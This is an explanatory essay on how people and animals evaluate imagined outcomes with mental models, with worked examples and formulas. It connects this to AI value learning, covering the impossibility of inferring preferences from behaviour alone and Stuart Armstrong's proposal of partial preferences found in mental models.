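# Model-based evaluation in human decisions and what it reveals about preferences

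## What it means to evaluate an outcome with a mental model

People often find out whether they want something by imagining it. Someone weighing a job in another city pictures the commute, the flat and the weekends away from old friends, and notices how each picture feels. These pictures come from a mental model, an internal representation of a situation that lets a person predict what would happen in it. Model-based evaluation means judging an option by predicting its outcomes with such a model and valuing those outcomes now. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes everyday choices similarly in *On Valence* (2023). He writes that people imagine alternative actions and outcomes, respond to each with a more or less pleasant feeling, and generally choose whichever feels most pleasant unless an existing goal gets in the way.

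Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have studied how people use mental models to evaluate outcomes. The process also bears on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. Behaviour includes habits, reflexes and mistakes, so people's judgements of imagined outcomes might be a better guide to what they want than their actions. It is much less clear whether an outside observer can find out what those judgements are.

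Researchers did not always accept that animals predict outcomes. Edward Thorndike, an early learning theorist, held that reward "stamps in" a link between a stimulus and a response, and that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn something like a map, which includes which actions lead to which outcomes. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the two accounts make different predictions when an outcome suddenly loses its value.

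### The lever and the poisoned cheese

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then somebody poisons the cheese. Does the rat keep pressing? *The Humans Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this case from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

A rat that evaluates the lever with a model needs two pieces of information: that pressing produces cheese, and what cheese is worth to it at present. The value of pressing is then an expected value over the predicted outcomes:

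V(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) × R(outcome)

To evaluate pressing a lever, a rat can multiply the probability that pressing brings about each possible outcome by what that outcome is worth now, then add up the results. If pressing always yields cheese and cheese is worth 1, pressing is worth 1. Once the rat's model assigns the cheese a value of −1 because it is poisoned, pressing is worth −1, and the rat can work this out without pressing again. If only 70% of presses yielded cheese, the value would go from 0.7 to −0.7. Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* gives the general version for tasks with many steps, where the animal has to add up rewards along every branch of a tree of possible futures, which takes time and a lot of computation.

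Model-free evaluation avoids the work. It judges an option by a stored value learned from past reward, without representing the outcome. After each press the stored value moves some way towards whatever the press just brought:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

Here r is the reward received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the rat got and what it expected. (In a task with several steps, r also includes the stored value of the situation the animal lands in.)

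If the stored value starts at 1.0, the learning rate is 0.2, and each press now brings a tasting worth −1, the first prediction error is −2. A fifth of that is −0.4, so the value drops to 0.6. Further tastings take it to 0.28, then 0.02, then −0.18. The rat therefore has to eat the poisoned cheese four times before the stored value of pressing the lever turns negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take seven tastings. The payoffs, 1 for the food and −1 after its pairing with poison, come from a computer simulation of the task in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

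In real experiments, the animal never gets those four tastings at the lever, so they can't correct the stored value. In the standard procedure that Drummond and Niv describe, experimenters train a rat to press for food, then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride after it has eaten that food. They then give it back the lever but deliver no food, so that only earlier learning can guide it. Rats with moderate training (four daily sessions, say) press much less, while rats with extensive training (around fifteen sessions) keep pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version of the test, in which the mice could fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had been working for. Mice with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour. Psychologists' tests of planning in people build on the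 same contrast.

An animal can use both kinds of evaluation within a few seconds. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less. One explanation, which Drummond and Niv take from work by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Pulling the chain is one step from the food, so predicting its outcome is fairly reliable. Pressing the lever is further from the food, and because errors accumulate with each predicted step, a well-practised stored value may be more accurate there.

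Pavlovian evaluation is cruder than either. An agent automatically approaches attractive things and withdraws from aversive ones, regardless of the result. Dayan gives the example of an experiment in which food receded when animals walked towards it and came closer when they backed away. The animals could not help approaching it.

The three kinds overlap. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, discuss an experiment in which a lever slid into the cage just before rats received a squirt of brine as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Then the experimenters injected drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, before they had tasted the brine again, the rats approached and nibbled it. They did so almost as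 eagerly as they nibbled a lever that had always signaled sugar, although nibbling earned them nothing in either case. Any value stored from their past experience with the salt lever could only have been negative. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats were responding to a prediction of *salt*, which their bodies now needed, and so that even a Pavlovian reaction can depend on a model.

A model-based value changes at once only if the model already includes the outcome's new worth. If that worth comes from a memory of how a food tasted, the animal may have to taste the food again before the value changes. If people work the same way, someone who imagines an outcome may be valuing it by an out-of-date memory. An animal that keeps working for a food that has been paired with illness may also still be using a model, but a vague one. Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training, the predicted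 outcome may blur from one particular food into "something juicy and pleasant", which the animal doesn't associate with illness. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) treats model-based and model-free control as the ends of what is probably a spectrum.

None of this settles which kind of evaluation reflects a person's values. The LessWrong post tentatively proposes that people might, on reflection, accept the model-based system's preferences as their values and reject those of the other two systems. It also records the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship may turn out to be among the preferences rejected.

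### Reward, value, utility, wanting, liking

These words overlap in ordinary speech, and researchers in different fields use them differently.

In the theory behind the two equations, reward is what an agent gets at a given moment, and a reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from some point on. In Daw's chess example, reward comes with the winning position. A strong position in the middle of the game brings no reward, but it has high value because it tends to lead to a win.

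In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how rewards arise in the first place. A video game displays a score, but an animal eating an apple receives only sensations, such as taste, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. That worth depends on the animal's state. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that reward is progress towards a desired state. Water rewards a thirsty monkey because it brings the monkey closer to being hydrated, and it stops being rewarding once the thirst is gone.

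Economists mean something else by value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, define it as the worth of a single item on a common scale that includes apples, effort and free time. In the basic economic theory of choice, utility is only a set of numbers that represents a ranking, and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. If someone ranks tea above coffee above water, 3, 2, 1 and 90, 2, 1 represent this ranking equally well. Hausman (2023) writes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that utility "is not an object of desire".

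Wanting, the pull towards a thing, can differ from liking, the pleasure in having it. Juechems and Summerfield summarise a theory that an animal may like sugar because it has tasted good before, but that how much the animal wants sugar also depends on how hungry it is. In the salt experiment, the rats' sudden approach to the lever was an example of wanting. Some of them also licked their lips at it, which researchers take as a sign of liking. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to satisfy people's preferences. One reader of the LessWrong post feared that attending only to wanting would produce "a world we desire today but won't enjoy tomorrow".

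### Two readings of "preference"

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a preference is. On the behavioural reading, to prefer *a* to *b* is just to choose *a* over *b*, or to be disposed to choose it if given the choice. On the mentalistic reading, a preference is a state of mind, a comparison that helps explain the choice.

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading as an interpretation of decision theory. She points out that people choose from habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and that a theory that only describes the pattern in their choices can cover all of these, as well as the choices of pigeons. Her main argument is that the preferences in decision theory range over outcomes described so finely that it is hard to believe people have attitudes to them. One such outcome is drinking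 coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. When somebody reaches for the mug, the explanation is the much coarser fact that they want coffee.

Hausman, by contrast, defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a ranking of alternatives in light of everything the person considers relevant. He argues that choices reveal nothing about preferences until we know what the chooser believes. For example, a man who eats poisoned cheese because he thinks it is fresh has not shown that he prefers poisoned cheese. Hausman also argues that if preferring something only meant choosing it, a person's preference could not explain their choice.

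Thoma partly answers the point about beliefs. She grants that a theorist must describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that the man chose "fresh cheese", and she holds that this brings beliefs, but not desires, into the account. Her reply seems fair, but her reading appeals to economists because it leaves the mental process unspecified. A study of imagined outcomes needs the mentalistic reading because that process is its subject.

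To evaluate an outcome with a mental model, a person need only compare a couple of imagined outcomes on a few features. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's "partial preferences" are comparisons of this kind. Hausman's version of preferences demands more, namely complete and consistent rankings, which he regards as an idealisation that no actual person achieves. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on his dinner, his diet and the risk to his suit.

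### Comparing now, and comparing if asked

A momentary preference is a comparison between outcomes that a person makes at a given time, or would make then if briefly asked. This definition covers both actual and hypothetical comparisons, which are rather different.

A woman at a fruit stall compares an apple with an orange and decides she would rather have the orange. The comparison happens at a particular moment and might leave a trace in her brain activity. An hour later, she is on the bus, thinking about her sister. If a friend asked which fruit she preferred, she would still readily say "orange," but there is no ongoing comparison for a brain scanner to detect. Her preference is latent, a fact about how she would answer if asked.

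Asking people what they prefer may help create their answers. Hayden and Niv recount the view of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people often form preferences when they are asked, rather than reading them off an internal scale. These are called constructed preferences. The main evidence for them is that different ways of measuring what something is worth to the same person give different results. If preferences are constructed, "what would she say if asked?" may have a different answer for each way of asking. The form of the question therefore matters, and a one-step hypothetical, a short prompt that makes a person model a situation and judge it, should influence the answer as little as possible. Constructed preferences aren't necessarily arbitrary, though. Hayden and Niv allow that the process may repeatedly settle on the same answer.

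### What the evidence has to establish

Hayden and Niv argue that people make many choices without computing values, which raises the question of whether the mind makes comparisons of this kind at all. Someone can choose by checking one feature at a time and stopping when one decides the matter. Rules of thumb can even lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent set of values could produce. But people might still compare options even if they don't compute values. *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011) contrasts a "value-first" view of choice with a "comparison-only" view, on which people compare options directly, perhaps without computing any values. A person could judge one imagined evening better than another without assigning a number to either.

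If the brain does make comparisons, it might compare the outcomes themselves and then look for an action to match, or it might compare actions after effort and habit have already had their influence. Petracca examines a similar dispute between "good-based" and "action-based" models of choice, and argues that action-based models are necessary to explain decisions in the real world. The distinction matters because a signal from a comparison of actions would mix the person's judgement of the outcome with everything else that pushes them to act.

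An outside observer may not be able to recover the comparison. Hayden and Niv warn that brain activity that rises and falls with value may instead reflect attention, a planned movement or vigour, and choices in an experiment partly reflect a tendency to press the same button again. Successful prediction would not be enough either. An observer could use a stored value of 1.0 to predict correctly that an overtrained rat will press the lever, and still not know how the rat would rank poisoned cheese against no cheese. A person may also make a real comparison that no available measurement detects.

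## Why preferences may have to be sought inside the mind

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and AI researchers have automated this inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's actions and searches for the reward function behind them. To do this, it has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its rewards, usually that people pick the best option or that they pick better options more often than worse ones. But real people procrastinate, forget and misjudge, often in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that without any assumption about how rational a person is, even complete knowledge of their behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

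### The tea drinker

A policy specifies what a person would do in every situation they could be in. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the person's policy and has a perfect model of the environment. This observer would learn nothing by watching for longer, because it can already predict everything the person would do.

The observer still has to work out why the person behaves this way, and that explanation has two parts. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, errors included. A planner and a reward function fit the policy π if

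p(R) = π

In other words, a person with this planner and these rewards would act exactly as the observed person does.

Suppose Anna always takes tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
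| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards are |

Testing Anna in more situations, for instance by charging extra for tea, would not show whether she is rational or anti-rational. Suppose that tea is worth 0.5 to a rational Anna, coffee is worth 0, and losing 10p is worth −0.1. She takes the drink with the higher total. With a surcharge of 30p, tea comes to 0.2 and she still takes it. At 70p it comes to −0.2 and she switches to coffee. For an anti-rational Anna, every sign is reversed, so tea is worth −0.5 and losing 10p is worth 0.1, but she always takes the drink with the lower total. Tea comes to −0.2 at 30p and 0.2 at 70p, so she makes the same choices and switches to coffee at exactly the same price.

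Anna can't settle the matter by saying that she loves tea, either. Speaking is another action in her policy, and someone who reliably acted against her own preferences might say the same thing.

Armstrong and Mindermann's general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy, so every reward function fits. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without an extra premise.

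It also matters for anyone who wants to help Anna. The regret of a course of action is the gap between what it achieves and what the best one would have achieved, measured by her true reward function. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant can't guarantee low regret by being cautious. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

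Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous in milder ways. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes neither the person's choices nor their preferences. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But the surcharge shows that the ambiguity between Anna's possible planners may remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

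### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would reject the anti-rational coffee-lover as a needlessly contorted explanation. Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't pick out the tea-lover here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

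Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Anna's behaviour in every situation is a million bits long (an invented number). Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also form such a program, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces what she does. So together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. But a line or two of extra code can turn the million-bit program into a planner and reward function that fit. One way is to use the program itself as the planner and set all rewards to zero, which gives the fixed habit. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else, and have the planner pick the highest reward. Anna is then perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner pick the lowest one makes her anti-rational instead. These degenerate explanations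 are all about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

A sensible account of Anna might be that she likes tea, hates queuing and overestimates how much she will get done before lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account like this is considerably longer, because it has to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so a sensible account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The paper argues for this conclusion but presents it as an unproven conjecture.

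A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. An observer can take any sensible planner and reward function, reverse the signs in both, and get an explanation of almost the same length that fits the behaviour equally well. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite.

One loophole is that program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. But they would have to know the right answer to design it. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that measures counting running time as well as length don't rule out the degenerate explanations. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three explanations in the table, but probably not a mixture in which Anna acts from habit in half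 of all situations and gets exactly what she wants in the other half.

Another objection is that separating goals from methods often makes a description shorter. One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of a hockey game. When the teams switch ends after the first period, a description that includes what each team is trying to do needs only one small change, while a list of movements has to be rewritten from scratch. This seems right, and it suggests that the shortest program for Anna's behaviour may well contain something like goals. But Occam's razor still can't identify her rewards, because someone defending the fixed-habit explanation can call that whole program, goals included, the planner. The goals would be somewhere in the code, but neither Anna's behaviour nor the length of the code would show that they are her rewards.

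Nobody seriously believes in the anti-rational coffee-lover, and people guess each other's wishes fairly well every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because no observation can establish them by itself. They hope a few modest assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

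Assuming that people aren't systematically perverse would settle the coffee-lover's case, but harder cases would remain. Someone who resolves every morning to give up smoking and lights a cigarette every evening may want to smoke and make insincere resolutions, or may want to stop and lack self-control. Both explanations are ordinary, and people who know the smoker well might disagree about which is true.

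### What remains ambiguous with a known planner

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an observer who knows the planner could learn about the reward function from an infinite amount of each kind of data. If two reward functions would produce the same data, the observer cannot use that data to tell them apart, and the reward function is only partially identifiable.

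One ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Anna often visits a café that randomly serves tea half the time and coffee half the time, and an observer sees only whether she goes. A visit is worth 0.5 on average whether she values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 or the reverse, so the observer can't tell which she prefers. If the café then starts serving coffee nine times out of ten, a visit is worth 0.1 to a tea-lover and 0.9 to a coffee-lover, and an assistant that had settled on the wrong reward function would send her to the wrong place. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment works differently from the one in which the program learned, the learned rewards may imply any value at all. The result requires that rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as they do in the café.

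Another ambiguity concerns timing. An observer may be unable to tell whether Anna values drinking her tea or reaching the kettle, if the rewards at each step can be adjusted without changing how complete routes rank by total reward. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to plan her route to the kettle. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these ambiguities are harmless for computing the best policy in the same environment. They matter more to someone who wants to know what Anna cares about, or to help her in a new environment.

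Comparisons can reveal more than actions. In a common model of noisy choice, the probability that Anna judges tea better than coffee is

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more tea is worth to her, and β is how sensitive her judgements are to differences in worth. If β is 1 and she picks tea 73% of the time, d is about 1. If she picks it 88% of the time, d is about 2. Her mistakes reveal how strong the preference is. If she never made a mistake, the observer would learn only which drink she ranks higher. With enough noisy comparisons between short stretches of experience, and not just complete ones, the observer could recover the rewards of everything that can actually happen.

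This is encouraging for studying how people judge imagined outcomes, since such judgements are comparisons. But the result holds only if people's errors follow the equation exactly and the observer knows β, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on the form of the noise.

In practice, any planner that a researcher writes down will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the planner an observer can tolerate. They note, for example, that most programs assume people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop for short delays and a gentler one after that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis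 of ambiguity to such agents. Better psychology should help. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners led to large errors about rewards, and the errors shrank as the planners improved. But Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could remove every error from a planner, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

### Opening the box

If behaviour is not enough to reveal preferences, perhaps the observer should look at the process that produces it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which this would work. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Only a player with the two remaining tens could beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and the hand ends.

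She may have called because she wants Bob's money and thinks he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program whose code somebody can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Anyone reading the code could see which Alice was playing. In real life, people would find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour would require a great many normative assumptions.

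The code settles the matter only because its variables have informative and accurate names, such as one for the probability of winning. The parts of a brain have no such labels. Armstrong's later work therefore distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any situation but can't see how it decides. White-box access also shows the mechanism, including which parts send signals to which, but not what any of them mean. With structured white-box access, the observer also has labels that correctly identify the parts as beliefs, preferences and so on. A brain recording provides a little white-box access, and a researcher has to supply the labels to infer someone's preferences from it.

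An observer who infers a mechanism from behaviour and then labels its parts can go wrong at both steps. Many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, as Alice's two programs do, and an observer can label the same mechanism in many ways. For example, a diagram might have three boxes, with beliefs and preferences both feeding into a box that selects actions. Someone who erased the labels could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and the arrows would still make sense. They could also expand the action box until it contained almost the whole agent and beliefs and preferences were only wires leading into it, which would again explain the agent's behaviour as a fixed habit. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide from behaviour to mechanism, but not from mechanism to labels.

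Labels therefore need assumptions of their own. Armstrong suggests some that most people would accept, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. A handful of these might be enough for a program to find the rest, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so entangled in the brain that even a long list of examples wouldn't be enough to separate them. Armstrong treats this as a question for research, and evidence from psychology and neuroscience can bear directly on it.

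### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in mental models. In *Partial preferences and models*, he considers whether to walk or run home. A few things matter to the decision, such as how tired he is, how people might look at him, or whether there is a monster behind him. He calls these foreground variables. The GDP of Sweden and the distance to the Voyager 2 spacecraft are background variables, which his mental model leaves out. His partial preference is the judgement that running is better than walking, or the reverse, with the background held constant.

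The background makes no difference only while it stays within a reasonable range. Someone would certainly run if Voyager 2 were about to hit them on the head. People rarely know the limits of that range, and Armstrong accepts that their ideas about the background are often mistaken. Someone may be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how many people die of malaria and still walk home the same way.

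In a more formal version, M is the mental model, a set of variables with the values each could take. J is the person's judgement within the model. It takes two situations and returns a number, which is positive if the first is better and negative if the second is. The size of the number is the strength of the preference, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. If J(run, walk) is 2, then J(walk, run) is −2. J has no value for most pairs of situations, because the person hasn't compared them.

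Armstrong illustrates this with gossip. Someone is thinking about four friends, any two of whom may be sleeping together. There are six possible couples, and the two friends outside each couple may have beliefs about it, which adds twelve variables. A person who values honesty might judge it worse for one friend to believe something false about two others than to believe the truth, all else equal. J for that pair of situations might then be −1. This comparison doesn't determine whether any of the affairs is a good idea.

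At any moment a person is using one or two such models, or none. Armstrong therefore adds the judgements that a person would make if something prompted them. These prompts, called one-step hypotheticals, can be as slight as a question from a friend, an email or something on television in the background. The person doesn't need to answer aloud. Armstrong then defines a map f from every possible prompt at a given time to the model and judgement, (M, J), that the prompt would produce. In this reference's terms, f covers a person's latent momentary preferences as well as any comparison already going on.

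Nobody could ask a person all of these questions, so an AI system would have to estimate f from a small sample. Armstrong would allow a period of perhaps a week, since few moments are good for reflection, but would count each prompt only as if it were the first in that period, so that earlier questions don't shape later answers. He expects answers to contradict one another when the wording or timing changes. He also knows that asking may create a preference that wasn't there, a problem that elicitation studies address.

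Some answers involve too much thought to count as partial preferences. During the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, the flames threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Armstrong imagines that ten firefighters could have gone in to save it, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. Someone might answer at once that no object is worth a human life, which is a partial preference. When Armstrong considers the question himself, he weighs the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the age of the firefighters and the fact that they had chosen a dangerous job, and reminds himself not to favour the status quo. He regards his eventual answer as a combination of many partial preferences, joined by a way of reasoning, so no single model contains it.

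The formal definition took several attempts. The original compared only two values of the foreground, so it couldn't express a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better". In *Toy model piece #1*, from July 2019, Armstrong replaced it with a preorder, a ranking that may leave many pairs unranked. In a preorder, every world is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Otherwise identical worlds with one, two and three people smiling now form a chain. Armstrong turns the chain into numbers by spacing the worlds evenly around zero, at −2, 0 and 2.

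A reader saw a problem with this. Suppose a person has one preference about lives in which everyone has enough to eat, and another about lives in extreme poverty. Each preference produces its own chain. Centring each chain on zero makes the good lives and the terrible ones equal on average, even though the person never judged them equal or compared them within either model.

By September Armstrong had replaced the preorder too, because it allowed many strange structures that nobody seems to have in mind. The simpler version in *Toy model piece #4* pairs each world with a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one person fewer. Another reader pointed to a limit of this version, asking how it could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches when each world can have only one worse partner. Armstrong had already written in the July post that the best way to represent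 partial preferences is an empirical question that depends on how people model things. Some definition along these lines may fit if people's mental models turn out to hold little more than a few features at a time, but it may not if people judge imagined situations by an overall impression, with no separate foreground.

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it does not rule out finding preferences in people's mental models, which are internal. Two people who act identically may have different models, so on Armstrong's definition they may have different preferences. This conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, and Armstrong accepts this conflict.

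No fact about the brain establishes that judgements inside mental models are what a person *really* wants. Armstrong therefore calls his decision to count them as preferences a normative assumption. Someone else could count only the judgements that survive a month's reflection, or only those that lead to action, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Armstrong's assumption is still attractive, partly because it handles mistaken beliefs well. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly imagines that it would make him happy and respected, his mental model shows that he wants happiness and respect.

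A researcher looking for preferences inside the mind would still have to recognise a judgement and tell whether it is positive or negative. Suppose a patch of a person's brain becomes more active when they imagine tea than when they imagine coffee. This might mean that they find tea better, that they find it worse, or only that they imagine it more vividly. If the researcher mislabels the signal, the same reversal that defeats Occam's razor can reappear. It is less troubling here because the researcher can compare the signal with smiles, bodily reactions and answers to easy questions. Those comparisons rest on further assumptions, such as that hungry people like food and that burns hurt, but few people would dispute them.

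### A hidden utility function?

Luke Muehlhauser made a bolder suggestion in 2012, in the LessWrong post that took the poisoned cheese example from Dayan's chapter. People's choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory, so no utility function describes them. Muehlhauser asked what would follow if these violations occur because three systems, model-based, model-free and Pavlovian, feed conflicting values into a single choice. If they do, and if people would on reflection disown the model-free and Pavlovian values, and the model-based system alone behaves roughly as if it had a utility function, then each person might have a "hidden" utility function that the other two systems obscure. It would then be much easier to work out what people want.

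According to the post, researchers hadn't established how the three systems combine to produce a choice, how they affect each other beforehand, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. The last question is crucial because a person can predict outcomes with a model and still value them inconsistently, for example by caring about money in one comparison and about fairness in the next. Armstrong's proposal doesn't need coherence at this stage. He expects partial preferences to contradict each other and plans to weigh those preferences against each other later.

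One reader of the post asked whether any creature can be given a utility function by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann later used the same construction for their perfectly rational Anna. Muehlhauser's suggestion therefore has to be about a mechanism in the brain, because it would be trivially true as a claim about behaviour.

Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might be lost along with the other two systems because the suggestion seemed too convenient. When people hear about the trolley problem, they want to say that there must be some other way to stop the trolley. The idea of a tidy utility function inside the brain had a similar appeal for him, which made him suspicious of it.

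The psychologist Fiery Cushman's 2013 account of moral judgement offers a way to test this worry. Cushman proposed that people judge harmful acts by two routes, which he linked to model-based and model-free learning. They can predict an act's outcome and judge that, or they can react to the act itself because similar acts have turned out badly before. This would explain why people respond differently to two versions of the trolley problem. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. Most people have learned since early childhood that pushing others leads to trouble, but have no such experience with flipping switches. In a related experiment, Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing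 a fake gun at an experimenter. The volunteers knew nobody would get hurt, yet they had a stronger physical stress reaction than people who only watched.

If Cushman is right, part of what many people regard as their conscience is model-free. Someone who kept only the model-based system would lose much of their horror at pushing the man. Some philosophers would call this an improvement, since five lives are more than one. Many other people would feel they had lost something they valued. They would not disown the model-free system on reflection, though Muehlhauser's argument requires them to. The objection therefore holds for moral inhibitions.

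It is less clear that Cushman's account covers love and friendship. The account is mainly about harm, and a friend's happiness is an outcome that a mental model can include. Loyalty may be a better example for Yudkowsky. A person who would never read a friend's diary, even if the friend were certain not to find out, seems to be reacting to the act itself. But their mental model might count the act as part of the outcome, as "a world in which I have betrayed her", in which case the model-based system would preserve the loyalty too. An outside observer may not be able to tell which is happening.

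A mental model predicts what will happen, but something still has to assign value to the prediction. If Carruthers is right that people respond to imagined outcomes with pleasant or unpleasant feelings, those feelings may depend a good deal on reflexes and past rewards. The dependence ran the other way in the salt-deprived rats, whose Pavlovian attraction to the lever relied on a prediction of salt. In either case, nobody could separate the model-based system from the others and keep its values intact. Another reader of the post noted that natural selection acted only on the combined output of all three systems, and saw no reason to trust any of them in isolation.

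### Is there a preference in there to find?

Some critics doubt that better access would help, even in principle. One wondered whether a "preference" might be a summary that exists only for an observer. The brain could contain many quantities from which an observer could compute the person's preference, without any part of the brain doing that computation. Similarly, an observer can calculate a room's average temperature, though no object in the room corresponds to it.

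Armstrong largely agrees. He sees preferences as a way of interpreting an agent, though the interpretation may turn out to be natural once people have worked out what they mean by the word. That seems reasonable for preferences in general, but it is a weaker answer for partial preferences, which are supposed to be judgements that a person actually makes. If the brain never compares imagined situations, and only produces actions from which an observer can calculate a comparison, then partial preferences of the kind Armstrong describes do not exist.

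A related criticism concerns the level at which an observer describes the brain. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that human values show up only in a narrow band of description, above biology and below population statistics. "I want to stay healthy", for example, refers to health, not to organs or cells. At present, looking after someone's health is much the same as looking after their organs, but better technology might change that. Someone who cares about their health, unlike someone who cares about their organs, could be happy to become a cyborg. An AI system that learned only to predict people as accurately as possible might end up modelling them at the level of cells, and would then extend their values to new situations in ways they wouldn't recognise.

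To avoid this, the system would have to describe people roughly as they describe each other, as agents with beliefs and desires, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. The criticism is that Armstrong's method may need a full artificial version of this stance for its first step, identifying the mental model someone is using. A reader replied that travellers learn the values of people in other countries fairly well, even though no two human brains encode the world identically. The critic answered that travellers probably do this by learning which concepts their hosts use, and that they can ask their hosts about their values. An AI system working from snippets of behaviour would be worse off. The disagreement is partly about how well future systems will generalise, but it also suggests that recording more neurons won't be enough if nobody knows which description of them to use.

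The most radical criticism is that there is no true preference to find. According to one of Armstrong's readers, people are clusters of atoms, and they have preferences only under some simplified description of them. Once an AI system's designers have chosen a description and a procedure for reading preferences from it, the system has nothing else to check its answer against. It can only try to model people as they would want to be modelled. Armstrong says this is why he speaks of *synthesising* a person's preferences instead of learning them. The reader replied that it would be a public relations problem to begin every explanation of value learning by saying that humans don't have actual preferences. Armstrong suggested the milder claim that humans have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI system has to look for a good approximation.

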